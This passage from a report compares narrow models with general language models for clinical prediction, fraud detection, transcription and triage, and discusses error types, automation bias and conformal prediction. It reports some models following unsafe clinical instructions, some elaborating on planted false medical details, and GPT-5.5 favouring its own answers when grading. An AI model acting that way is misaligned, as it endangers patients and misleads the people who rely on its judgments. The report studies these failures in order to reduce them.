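On a second measure, which gives more weight to the accuracy of the alerts, one of Google's Gemini models narrowly beat the best traditional model at predicting early intensive care, by 0.854 to 0.847. Wang and colleagues found no other exception. They also left the traditional models on their default settings, so the results may understate the narrow models' lead. But the language models they tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

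Oddly, 13 of the 15 language models did worse than chance at predicting readmission. The label may explain this. More than a quarter of the patients died in hospital, so they could not be readmitted. If they were labelled "not readmitted", a model that predicted the sickest patients would return would rank many of them wrongly. A narrow model would learn from its training cases that the sickest patients were often labelled this way. This would raise its score, but would be of little use to a hospital that wants to know which surviving patients need a follow-up call.

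General models do better when the evidence is in doctors' and nurses' notes. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used notes from 702 hospital admissions to create questions such as whether a patient would need dialysis before going home. They trained an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download) on 6,400 questions and tested it on 500 others. Training raised its AUC from 0.70 to 0.80, the same as GPT-5's without that training. The two models' stated probabilities were also almost equally accurate.

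The study included a baseline that gave every question the same probability, 24.8%, the average rate in the training data. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.200 (lower is better). The untrained open-weight model scored 0.199, while GPT-5 and the trained model both scored about 0.145. The untrained model could rank patients to some extent, but its probabilities were only about as accurate as the baseline's.

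Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the training method. Another language model wrote the questions and determined the answers. Their trained model accepts any question about a patient and writes out its reasoning, so it is a restricted general model rather than a narrow one.

### Credit and fraud

The results for credit default resemble those in medicine. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for boosted decision trees and 0.67 for the best of three small language models. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), Datta and Prahallad used a public dataset of credit card customers. A random forest (the combined vote of many decision trees) scored 0.79, and a language model given a few examples scored 0.72. The language model caught more of the defaults, but that result depends on the thresholds for flagging a customer,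 and a bank could lower the forest's threshold to catch more. When the researchers added the forest's predicted probability of default to the prompt, the language model's AUC rose to 0.78.

In fraud detection, a general model's performance depends heavily on the information it is given. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested open-weight language models on four public datasets in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's Gemma 3-12B scored 0.00 on one of the credit card datasets when each request contained only the payment to be classified. Adding 20 similar past payments, each marked as fraud or not, raised the score to 0.79. Overall, the language models still lagged behind specialized classifiers.

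The same researchers' 2026 study used newer models and 16,140 payments, of which 813 were fraudulent. The narrow model was CatBoost, which uses boosted decision trees. The table shows the difference in percentage points between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and CatBoost as Tan and colleagues gave Claude more help.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work with | Share of frauds caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
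|---|---|---|
| The current payment only | −21.6 | −8.0 |
| The customer's recent payments as well | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Recent payments, plus rules added each week | +12.3 | +4.5 |

A second language model proposed the weekly rules, and conventional software accepted a rule only if confirmed past outcomes supported it. The full system also caught 8.1 percentage points more of the fraud than a version of CatBoost that the researchers retrained during the test, with about the same share of correct alerts. The largest difference came in the eighth week, when a coordinated attack produced 206 frauds of a new kind. The system caught 41.7 points more of them than the original CatBoost model, while the retrained version caught only 9.2 points more than the original.

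This is the best evidence so far for a general model on a task that banks usually give to narrow ones, but some of the gain came from the payment history. A small neural network trained on the same kind of history caught 6.5 percentage points more fraud than CatBoost, but raised more false alarms. The language-model system also blocked more payments than CatBoost (6.1% compared with 5%) and took longer on each one (about 1.5 seconds compared with less than a tenth of a second). The researchers, who did the work at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, propose using it only for risky or ambiguous payments that a conventional model forwards to it.

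The test data also contained only a sample of the legitimate payments, which raised the fraud rate to 5%. In normal traffic, where fraud is usually much rarer, a larger share of any model's alerts would be false.

### Finding information in text

A narrow model can read both text and tables. Developers can train BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to output only labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) compared two BERT models with five generative models, including GPT-5.2. The models had to find sentences that call for action, such as a repeat blood test, in 100 hospital discharge summaries and sort them into seven categories. About 11% of the 15,591 sentences called for action.

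The better BERT model had an F1 score of 0.87 for finding these sentences, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.2. It also sorted them better, scoring 0.67 to GPT-5.2's 0.57. The gap was wider for instructions about medication, at 0.67 to 0.41, but Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than BERT on instructions about laboratory tests.

Yet the paper reports that GPT-5.2 beat BERT at finding the sentences, by 0.895 to 0.668. This appears to compare two different averages. GPT-5.2's figure averages its scores for "action" and "no action", and "no action" is easy because it covers most sentences. BERT's figure matches its average over the seven categories. Anyone who relied on the reported comparison would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 finds more of the actions.

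The labels also favoured BERT. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled every sentence under certain headings as a "patient instruction". When a general model correctly labelled an order to stop taking a drug as a medication change as well, the test could count the extra label as an error. BERT had learned the convention from its training data. A hospital can deal with this by asking clinicians to re-read the cases where either model disagrees with the label, without telling them which model gave which answer.

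General models have a clearer advantage when staff can ask any question. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight language models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone screening or treatment for breast cancer. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly, while a baseline that searched for matching text scored 45.4%. Models adapted to medicine or to Finnish did no better overall than general ones. Llama-3.1-70B was significantly better than a model that scored 92.7% (McNemar's test), but the differences among the leading models were not statistically significant.

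Some results differed greatly from the average. On whether a patient had received treatment before surgery, accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% depending on the model. Saukkoriipi and colleagues judged that 2.9% of the best model's answers contained clinically significant errors. The study didn't include a trained narrow model, so it shows only that general models beat a crude rule. Still, a hospital would need a separate set of labels to train a narrow model for each question, which is impractical when doctors make up the questions as they go.

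### The dispute over clinical chatbots

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a hotly debated study in which three general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer doctors' questions. Neither product is a narrow model. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin used 500 items each from MedQA, a public test with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of medical conversations. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on both tests.

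| | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Some of these gaps are tiny. Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by 3 questions out of 500. The general models also did better on 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked an internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. On these questions, the two clinical products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

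Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the journal's reviewers had pointed out that general models may have been trained on the public tests' questions and answers, and the researchers added the 100 physicians' questions in response. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

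The chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner had a different complaint, which was that language models score the HealthBench answers and tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

Palmer reports that three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. This became *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, in which physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points. OpenEvidence still led, by a smaller margin, on HealthBench questions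 and among physicians without an OpenEvidence account.

The researchers do not work for the company, but it supplied the questions and ran the survey. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. The study also tested the worry about automated grading by using GPT-5.5 as a judge, and the model rated its own answers far more highly than the physicians did.

In both studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of product that won. NYU's physicians had typed short questions into a version of GPT, while OpenEvidence's users had written much longer ones. Both results may therefore be correct for their own users, and a hospital would learn more from testing the models on a few hundred of its own doctors' questions than from either study. A third study, which counted severe errors, favoured the clinical products. The scores are also going out of date. *OpenEvidence's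 new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a new OpenEvidence model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. In June, though, the company had criticized the use of that test.

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are language models that look up medical sources and write an answer, so they are specialized but not narrow. The dispute is about whether extra medical engineering improves a language model. Neither answer would affect the case for a narrow model that sorts referrals or reads mammograms.

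### Medical images and results in patients

General models can classify images after seeing only a few examples. Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, gave GPT-4V, an early general model with image input, a few labelled pictures of tissue along with each new one. GPT-4V matched or outperformed specialized neural networks on three classification tasks. This result is most relevant to a laboratory with only a handful of labelled images. It does not show that a general model would match a mammography network trained on hundreds of thousands of images.

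Narrow image models also have evidence from a large randomized trial in ordinary care, which none of the comparisons above provides. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*, followed about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other, a narrow model scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

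Screening with the model caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's main aim was to show that the new method was no worse, which it did. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

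The trial tested radiologists together with a model, not a model alone, and did not include a general model. It was feasible largely because the task was fixed. Every woman had the same examination, the software produced the same kind of score each time, and the researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed. A chatbot that answers thousands of questions has no single outcome to count, and its supplier may replace the model several times before a trial ends. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who studies these tools, told Palmer that the technology changes too fast for randomized trials to keep up. Researchers can still run trials of general models if they choose a specific use and keep the version fixed.

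### Which tasks favour which model

On the whole, these tests support using narrow models for fixed outputs and general models for varied text. The narrow models' advantage was clearest on tables of numbers and codes, such as those used to predict loan defaults or long hospital stays. These tasks depend largely on local facts, such as how often a certain kind of customer defaults or how a particular hospital's clerks use a code. A narrow model learns these facts from its training cases, while a general model has them only if the request includes them.

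General models did best on questions that change from day to day, and the fraud study suggests they can also help when criminals change their methods faster than a bank can retrain its narrow model. Neither type has a clear advantage at sorting text into fixed categories. BERT scored higher than GPT-5.2 on discharge summaries, but it needed hundreds of documents labelled by experts, and a hospital without them might reasonably accept GPT-5.2's lower score.

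Newer general models will probably shift these boundaries, since every general model in these studies now has a successor. Better reading and reasoning should help most with long records and with requests that contain many past cases. Rankings can also change quickly without a new model. In the fraud results, adding the customer's recent payments turned Claude Sonnet 4.6's large deficit in frauds caught into a small lead. But even a more capable model can't account for a hospital's coding habits unless someone supplies them.

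An organization that keeps its test set can check each new version of a model in days instead of relying on last year's results. It should keep the cases private and regularly add recent ones, because developers who repeatedly adjust a model to improve its score on the same cases end up fitting it to those cases.

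## Comparing how each model fails and whether staff would notice

Two models with the same number of errors can differ greatly in expected harm. A model that turns a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg could kill a patient, while one that misspells the drug's name makes an error that takes a pharmacist a minute to correct. An organization therefore has to sort the errors by kind, then estimate how severe each kind is and how many its staff would catch.

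### Sorting the errors

Suppose a hospital wants a list of each new patient's current medicines, taken from the family doctor's letter. A narrow model marks the medicines and doses in the letter, and ordinary software copies the marked words into a list. A general model reads the letter and writes the list itself. Each model makes 60 errors in 1,000 letters. The figures in this table are invented, but the columns would work for most tasks.

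| Kind of error | Harm of one uncaught error | Share staff catch | Narrow model's errors | General model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current medicine left out | 20 | 30% | 40 | 25 |
| Stopped medicine listed as current | 10 | 60% | 20 | 10 |
| Medicine or dose that is not in the letter | 50 | 40% | 0 | 25 |
| Total errors | | | 60 | 60 |
| Expected harm | | | 640 | 1,140 |

The general model does more harm because of the 25 entries it made up, which account for 750 of its 1,140 units (25 × 0.6 × 50). If the list linked every entry to a line of the letter, and staff then caught 90% of the made-up entries, those entries would do 125 units of harm. The general model's total would fall to 515, below the narrow model's. An accuracy test would show no difference between the two versions of the list.

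A hospital could fill in the severity column using the method in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctors checked 356 drafts for omissions, bias, invented content, and real information that the scribe had misreported or should have left out. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An irrelevant detail about the patient's computer skills scored 1, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes scored 4. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds.

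Omissions were the most common error, affecting 18% of the notes, while invented content affected 11.5%. But inventions were more often serious, with 9 of the 41 scoring 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. The doctors were volunteers judging notes of their own consultations, so they may not have noticed when a note left out something they had also forgotten.

The share of errors that staff catch is harder to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes one approach. People record their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and the researchers count how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgement. A hospital could do this with real errors the model made on its test set. It should mix them with correct cases at a realistic rate, because staff who expect many errors will look harder than usual.

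### Invented passages in transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, only turns speech into text, but it is not a narrow model because it generates open-ended text the way a language model does. When a recording contains no clear speech, it may write a plausible sentence that nobody said.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful. In one clip a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because people with aphasia pause more. The researchers found the inventions by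 running each clip twice and looking for differences, so they would have missed any that came out the same both times. Products from five other companies produced no comparable inventions on the 187 clips where Whisper had invented text.

Hospitals were already using the technology for medical consultations, although the clips were not recordings of those. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. (Schellmann also co-wrote the study.) Nabla knew about the problem, said it was working on it, and required clinicians to check each note. However, its tool erased the original audio, so clinicians who doubted a sentence could check it only against their memory.

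Whisper has improved, but it still invents text. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still caused this. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested a later version on recordings without speech. That version, which is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, wrote words for 62% of the clips of background room noise and 97% of the music clips. These rates are far higher than 1.4% because the clips isolate the conditions that trigger the fault. Retraining reduced the rate on room noise to 2.4% and also improved recognition of real phrases.

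Retraining can also make a model miss real speech. A version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it recognized just 41% of the phrases spoken in Zolkepli's test, compared with 70% for the original. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech models also wrote text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise.

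### Omissions and changing answers

A reader may notice an invented sentence because it is strange, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The omission rate was 3.45% and the invention rate was 1.47%. The reviewers judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

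General models also tend to answer the same question differently, which can be dangerous. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, in which language models faced the same clinical choice ten times. In about a fifth of these sets of ten, the type of answer changed at least once, sometimes from safe to potentially harmful.

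All six models in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* made less accurate diagnoses when simulated patients presented their cases in a biased way, so a tester should run each case several times, in several wordings, and record the worst answer as well as the usual one. Differences between runs can also expose errors, which is how Koenecke and colleagues found text that Whisper had made up. A narrow model normally returns the same score for the same input, so repeating the test doesn't show whether the score is right.

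### Confident mistakes in radiology

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence is a good guide to which answers need checking. They gave 34 open-weight models 200 multiple-choice questions on radiology. A radiologist had labelled the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. The researchers classed a high-risk error as overconfident if the model kept giving the same answer when they repeated the question.

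| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

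The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the single search, but also more dangerous overconfidence. This divergence between accuracy and safety was small, and the most accurate condition was still the safest. The result is a reason to count dangerous errors separately, alongside accuracy.

More worryingly, when the models were given only the question, their average confidence was 88% for high-risk errors, compared with 95% for correct answers. Confidence was measured by how consistently a model repeated an answer. Staff who checked only the inconsistent answers would have missed most of the dangerous ones. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions.

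The clean evidence produced by far the largest improvement, but the clinicians who wrote it knew the correct answers. That improvement is therefore an upper limit on what better information could achieve. The two search methods show how far a working system may fall short of it.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, used a general model to help decide which contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote the first version of the tool on his second day in the job. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them, according to the news organization ProPublica, which obtained the code.

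The model, an older one from OpenAI, received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Its instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they did not explain how a hospital works. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet services because they were several steps removed from patients. It flagged another contract despite finding none of the details it was looking for, on the grounds that there was no evidence of a link to patient care. ProPublica found that this contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

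Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Anyone could have checked the values against a public database, which would also have been a better source for them. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the values. A reviewer could catch the ceiling-lift error only by opening the contract and knowing what the equipment was for, and nothing in the model's tidy justification indicated that this was necessary.

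People made the final decisions. Lavingia passed the list to VA employees, and the department says contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each case several times. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and an email from that time limited justifications to 255 characters. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. It could not establish whether the tool had caused those cancellations.

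A narrow model would not have been a quick alternative, because training one would have required past contracts that experts had labelled as necessary or unnecessary.

### How narrow models fail

A narrow model's errors tend to repeat. If the model in the medicines example does not recognize a brand name that one clinic uses, it will leave that medicine off the list for every letter from that clinic. No single list looks unusual, and the overall error rate may stay low even though one group of patients bears most of the harm. The score that used cost as a stand-in for need had this effect on Black patients. General models can also fail one group more than others, as Whisper did with people who have aphasia, but a narrow model's errors are easier to count by group because they all take the same form.

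Too many false alarms cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which people stop responding. In the sepsis example at the start, 158 of the 200 alerts were false. Suppose the nurses act on only half of the alerts, without being able to tell which are real. They would respond to 21 of the 50 patients with sepsis instead of 42. The effective sensitivity would fall from 84% to 42%, even though the model had not changed.

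Staff also can't tell a wrong score from a right one by looking at it. A risk of 1% on the screen may belong to a healthy patient or to one whose sepsis the model has missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. Routine use had not revealed its weakness, but an independent test found an AUC of only 0.63.

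### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine has not flagged.

Even experts are prone to accepting wrong suggestions when the output is a simple score. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The paper also describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice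 reduced accuracy whichever label it carried, so part of the problem may be how people respond to advice in general, not only to advice from machines.

Fluent text can also mislead people. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about invented cases. Some received error-free advice, and others received advice with planted errors. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the second group's reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower. The gap probably overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because the first group had unusually good help.

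Evidence from real clinics supports this. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 consultations, and in 67 of these the clinician's final record fully or partly reflected it. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The advice also removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 consultations.

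But people do not always defer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that in an identification task, cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had accompanied urgent warnings. They judged 92% to be wholly or mostly safe, yet clinicians had not followed 23%. Rejecting good advice also does harm, and a test that counts only how often people accept bad advice will miss it.

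### Are a narrow model's errors easier to catch?

A narrow model's errors are easier to count. A hospital that uses one to sort referral letters can later compare every label with the consultant's decision. This helps the hospital judge the model, but it does little to help a clerk spot a mistake in today's letter, because a wrong "routine" label looks the same as a correct one. To check the label, the clerk must read the letter, which is the work the hospital bought the model to avoid.

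Text can help a reviewer, but only if it is quick to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to a line in a doctor's letter meets this condition, but a paragraph of reasoning about a scan may not, because the reviewer has to interpret the scan to judge the reasoning.

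The form of a model's advice can strongly affect whether radiologists follow it when it is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms, or with no advice. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, about 30% followed it if it came with little or no explanation, and step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to that figure. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, as many as 80% followed the wrong first choice.

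Overall, the group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12 percentage points more accurate than the group without advice. The researchers suggest that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but the near-identical rates of following wrong advice do not support this. The reasoning more likely helped them make better use of correct advice.

Links to sources help staff check what is in a list, but not notice what is missing from it. In the medicines example, links would not help them notice the 25 medicines that the general model left out. Narrow image models have the same limit. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram gives the radiologist something specific to examine, but in one study that Sánchez reviewed, readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer.

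None of these experiments tested the same staff on the same errors presented both as a score and as text with sources. A hospital that wants to know in which form its staff would catch the errors will have to run that test itself.

### What safeguards achieve

Safety reminders reduce a model's errors but still leave many. The Mount Sinai experiment tested 20 open-weight language models on 601 cases, 100 from a database of real patients and the rest variations on 50 written templates. Each model received clinical instructions, some of them unsafe, and chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Brief reminders encouraged the models to verify an instruction or refer the matter to someone else if it conflicted with safety. Nordqvist reports that with these reminders, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

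Reminders are easy to add, so this is a useful gain, but one choice in ten was still potentially harmful. The experiment tested whether models would follow bad instructions in prepared cases. It did not measure harm to patients, or whether reminders reduce other errors such as omissions. In an earlier Mount Sinai study, described by Medical Economics (2025), six models accepted and elaborated on false medical details in up to 83% of cases, and a cautionary prompt also reduced the problem without eliminating it.

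Asking a model again, or asking several models, may not reveal an error. Wind and colleagues put each question to eight of their models up to 20 times and took the most common answer, which changed the rate of high-risk errors by less than one percentage point. When they combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of the questions, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

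A human reviewer is usually the last safeguard. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), written for organizations introducing AI, describes a hypothetical manager who must check an AI tool's scores for job applicants and its reasons for them. She finds both plausible and changes nothing. The toolkit warns that reviewers need time, expertise and the authority to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A hospital can let staff correct the output with a single click and keep the recording or letter next to it.

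Staff can also record their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and it works whether the model produces a score or text. But it uses up much of the time the model saves, so a hospital could reserve it for decisions where an uncaught error would do the most harm, plus a small random sample of the rest. The random sample would show whether staff are still catching as many errors as in the original test.

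## Testing inputs unlike the training data

A test on an organization's own past cases predicts future errors only while new cases resemble the old ones. An out-of-distribution input differs from the data developers used to train or test a model. A hospital that replaces its scanners, merges with a neighbouring hospital or changes its forms will start sending its models such inputs, often without anyone noticing.

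### How inputs change

The data can change even when the patients stay the same. A new eye camera may capture less of the retina, and a new laboratory may report results in different units.

A new population changes the mix of cases. Suppose the sepsis model from the start of this report, whose alerts were right in 42 cases out of 200, is used at a hospital where only 1% of patients have sepsis instead of 5%. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, only about one alert in 20 will be right. They rarely do, because patients at a teaching hospital have more complicated illnesses than patients at a community hospital.

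Changes in people's behaviour are harder to spot. Suppose doctors used to order a certain blood test only when they suspected an infection, and a model learned to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then orders the test for everyone, each record still looks normal but means something different. The inputs alone can't show that the meaning has changed, so the hospital has to compare the model's predictions with outcomes.

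A model can also receive a type of case missing from its training data. In early 2020, a model that sorted chest X-rays into "normal" and "bacterial pneumonia" had no label for COVID-19.

### Why a narrow model answers anyway

Narrow models often keep their scores between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z), where *z* is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a simple model calculates a patient's risk of kidney failure from one blood test, creatinine, with *z* = 0.8 × creatinine − 4. (The weights are invented.) A healthy result of 1 milligram per decilitre gives a risk of 4%. If a new laboratory reports the same result in micromoles per litre, the figure becomes 88, *z* rises to 66, and the model returns a risk of practically 100%. The model's confidence is so high because the input is far outside the training data.

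Boosted decision trees also give a score to patients unlike those in the training data. The score is less extreme, because a tree that splits on whether creatinine is above 2 treats 3 and 88 alike. A model with several labels scales their probabilities to add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Developers can add an "other" label, but the model learns it only from the examples they thought to include.

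### What broad training adds

A general model may recognize 88 as a normal creatinine result in different units, because its training data included both conventions. It can also describe a photograph as showing a dog rather than a chest. A general model can also help when behaviour changes. In the payment-fraud study by Tan and colleagues, the system built on Claude handled a new kind of attack far better than a retrained narrow model, although the Claude system's weekly rule updates probably explain part of the lead.

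Buyers of a general model usually do not know what was in its training data, so a hospital cannot tell which of its patients are unlike that data, or whether the model did well on a test through skill or by memorizing published cases. Broad training can also be uneven, as suggested by the speech-to-text model Whisper, which invents text more often for speakers with aphasia.

There is little evidence on how language models perform when they move between hospitals. The broad comparison by Wang and colleagues used patients from only one Boston hospital. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics, whose patients probably differ from most of those in its training data, and found potentially harmful advice in about 8% of consultations. Without the same test in another country, nobody can say how much the setting contributed to that rate.

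### Checking inputs and confidence

An input-quality gate is the simplest protection. It checks each input before the model runs and rejects it if, for example, an image is blurred, a required blood test is missing or a value is physically impossible. A gate that accepts creatinine only between 0.1 and 30 would have rejected the creatinine value of 88, but an image-quality check would still accept a clear photograph of the wrong eye.

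The next check measures how far a case is from the training data. Software can put each measurement on a common scale, find the ten most similar training cases and calculate the average distance to them. It then does the same for a set of ordinary cases held back from training, and passes a new case to a person if its average distance is greater than that of 99% of the held-back cases. This can catch values that are ordinary individually but strange together, such as a very tall patient with the weight of a small child. However, the result depends on which features the software compares, and the model may handle an unusual patient well. The check also needs the training data, or a summary of it, from the supplier.

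A hospital could apply a confidence threshold to a narrow model's output, accepting labels with a stated probability above 80% and sending the rest to a person. This works well for borderline cases that resemble the training data, but it would have let the creatinine error through because the model's stated probability was close to 100%.

### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

The 80% threshold above is a guess. Conformal prediction instead calculates the threshold from past cases, with a guarantee about the error rate. It returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time.

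Suppose a hospital wants an error rate of at most 10% from its narrow model for referral letters. It takes 99 letters that consultants have labelled and the developers did not use in training. For each letter, it calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. If a letter was urgent and the model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.85, the score is 0.15.

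The hospital then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.70, then for each new letter the software keeps every label that scores 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.30.

| Probability of "urgent" | Probability of "routine" | Labels kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.15 | Urgent | The letter goes to the urgent queue |
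| 0.55 | 0.45 | Both | A consultant reads it |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | Routine | The letter goes to the routine queue |

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new letter from the 99 old ones, the score for its correct label is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. The correct label stays in the set if its score is among the lowest 90, so the chance is 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets with both labels, which means more work for the consultants.

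*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* applies the idea to predicting deaths from sepsis, using a boosted-tree model trained on 16,746 patients. When the prediction set contains both "survives" and "dies", the software flags the patient for a clinician to review.

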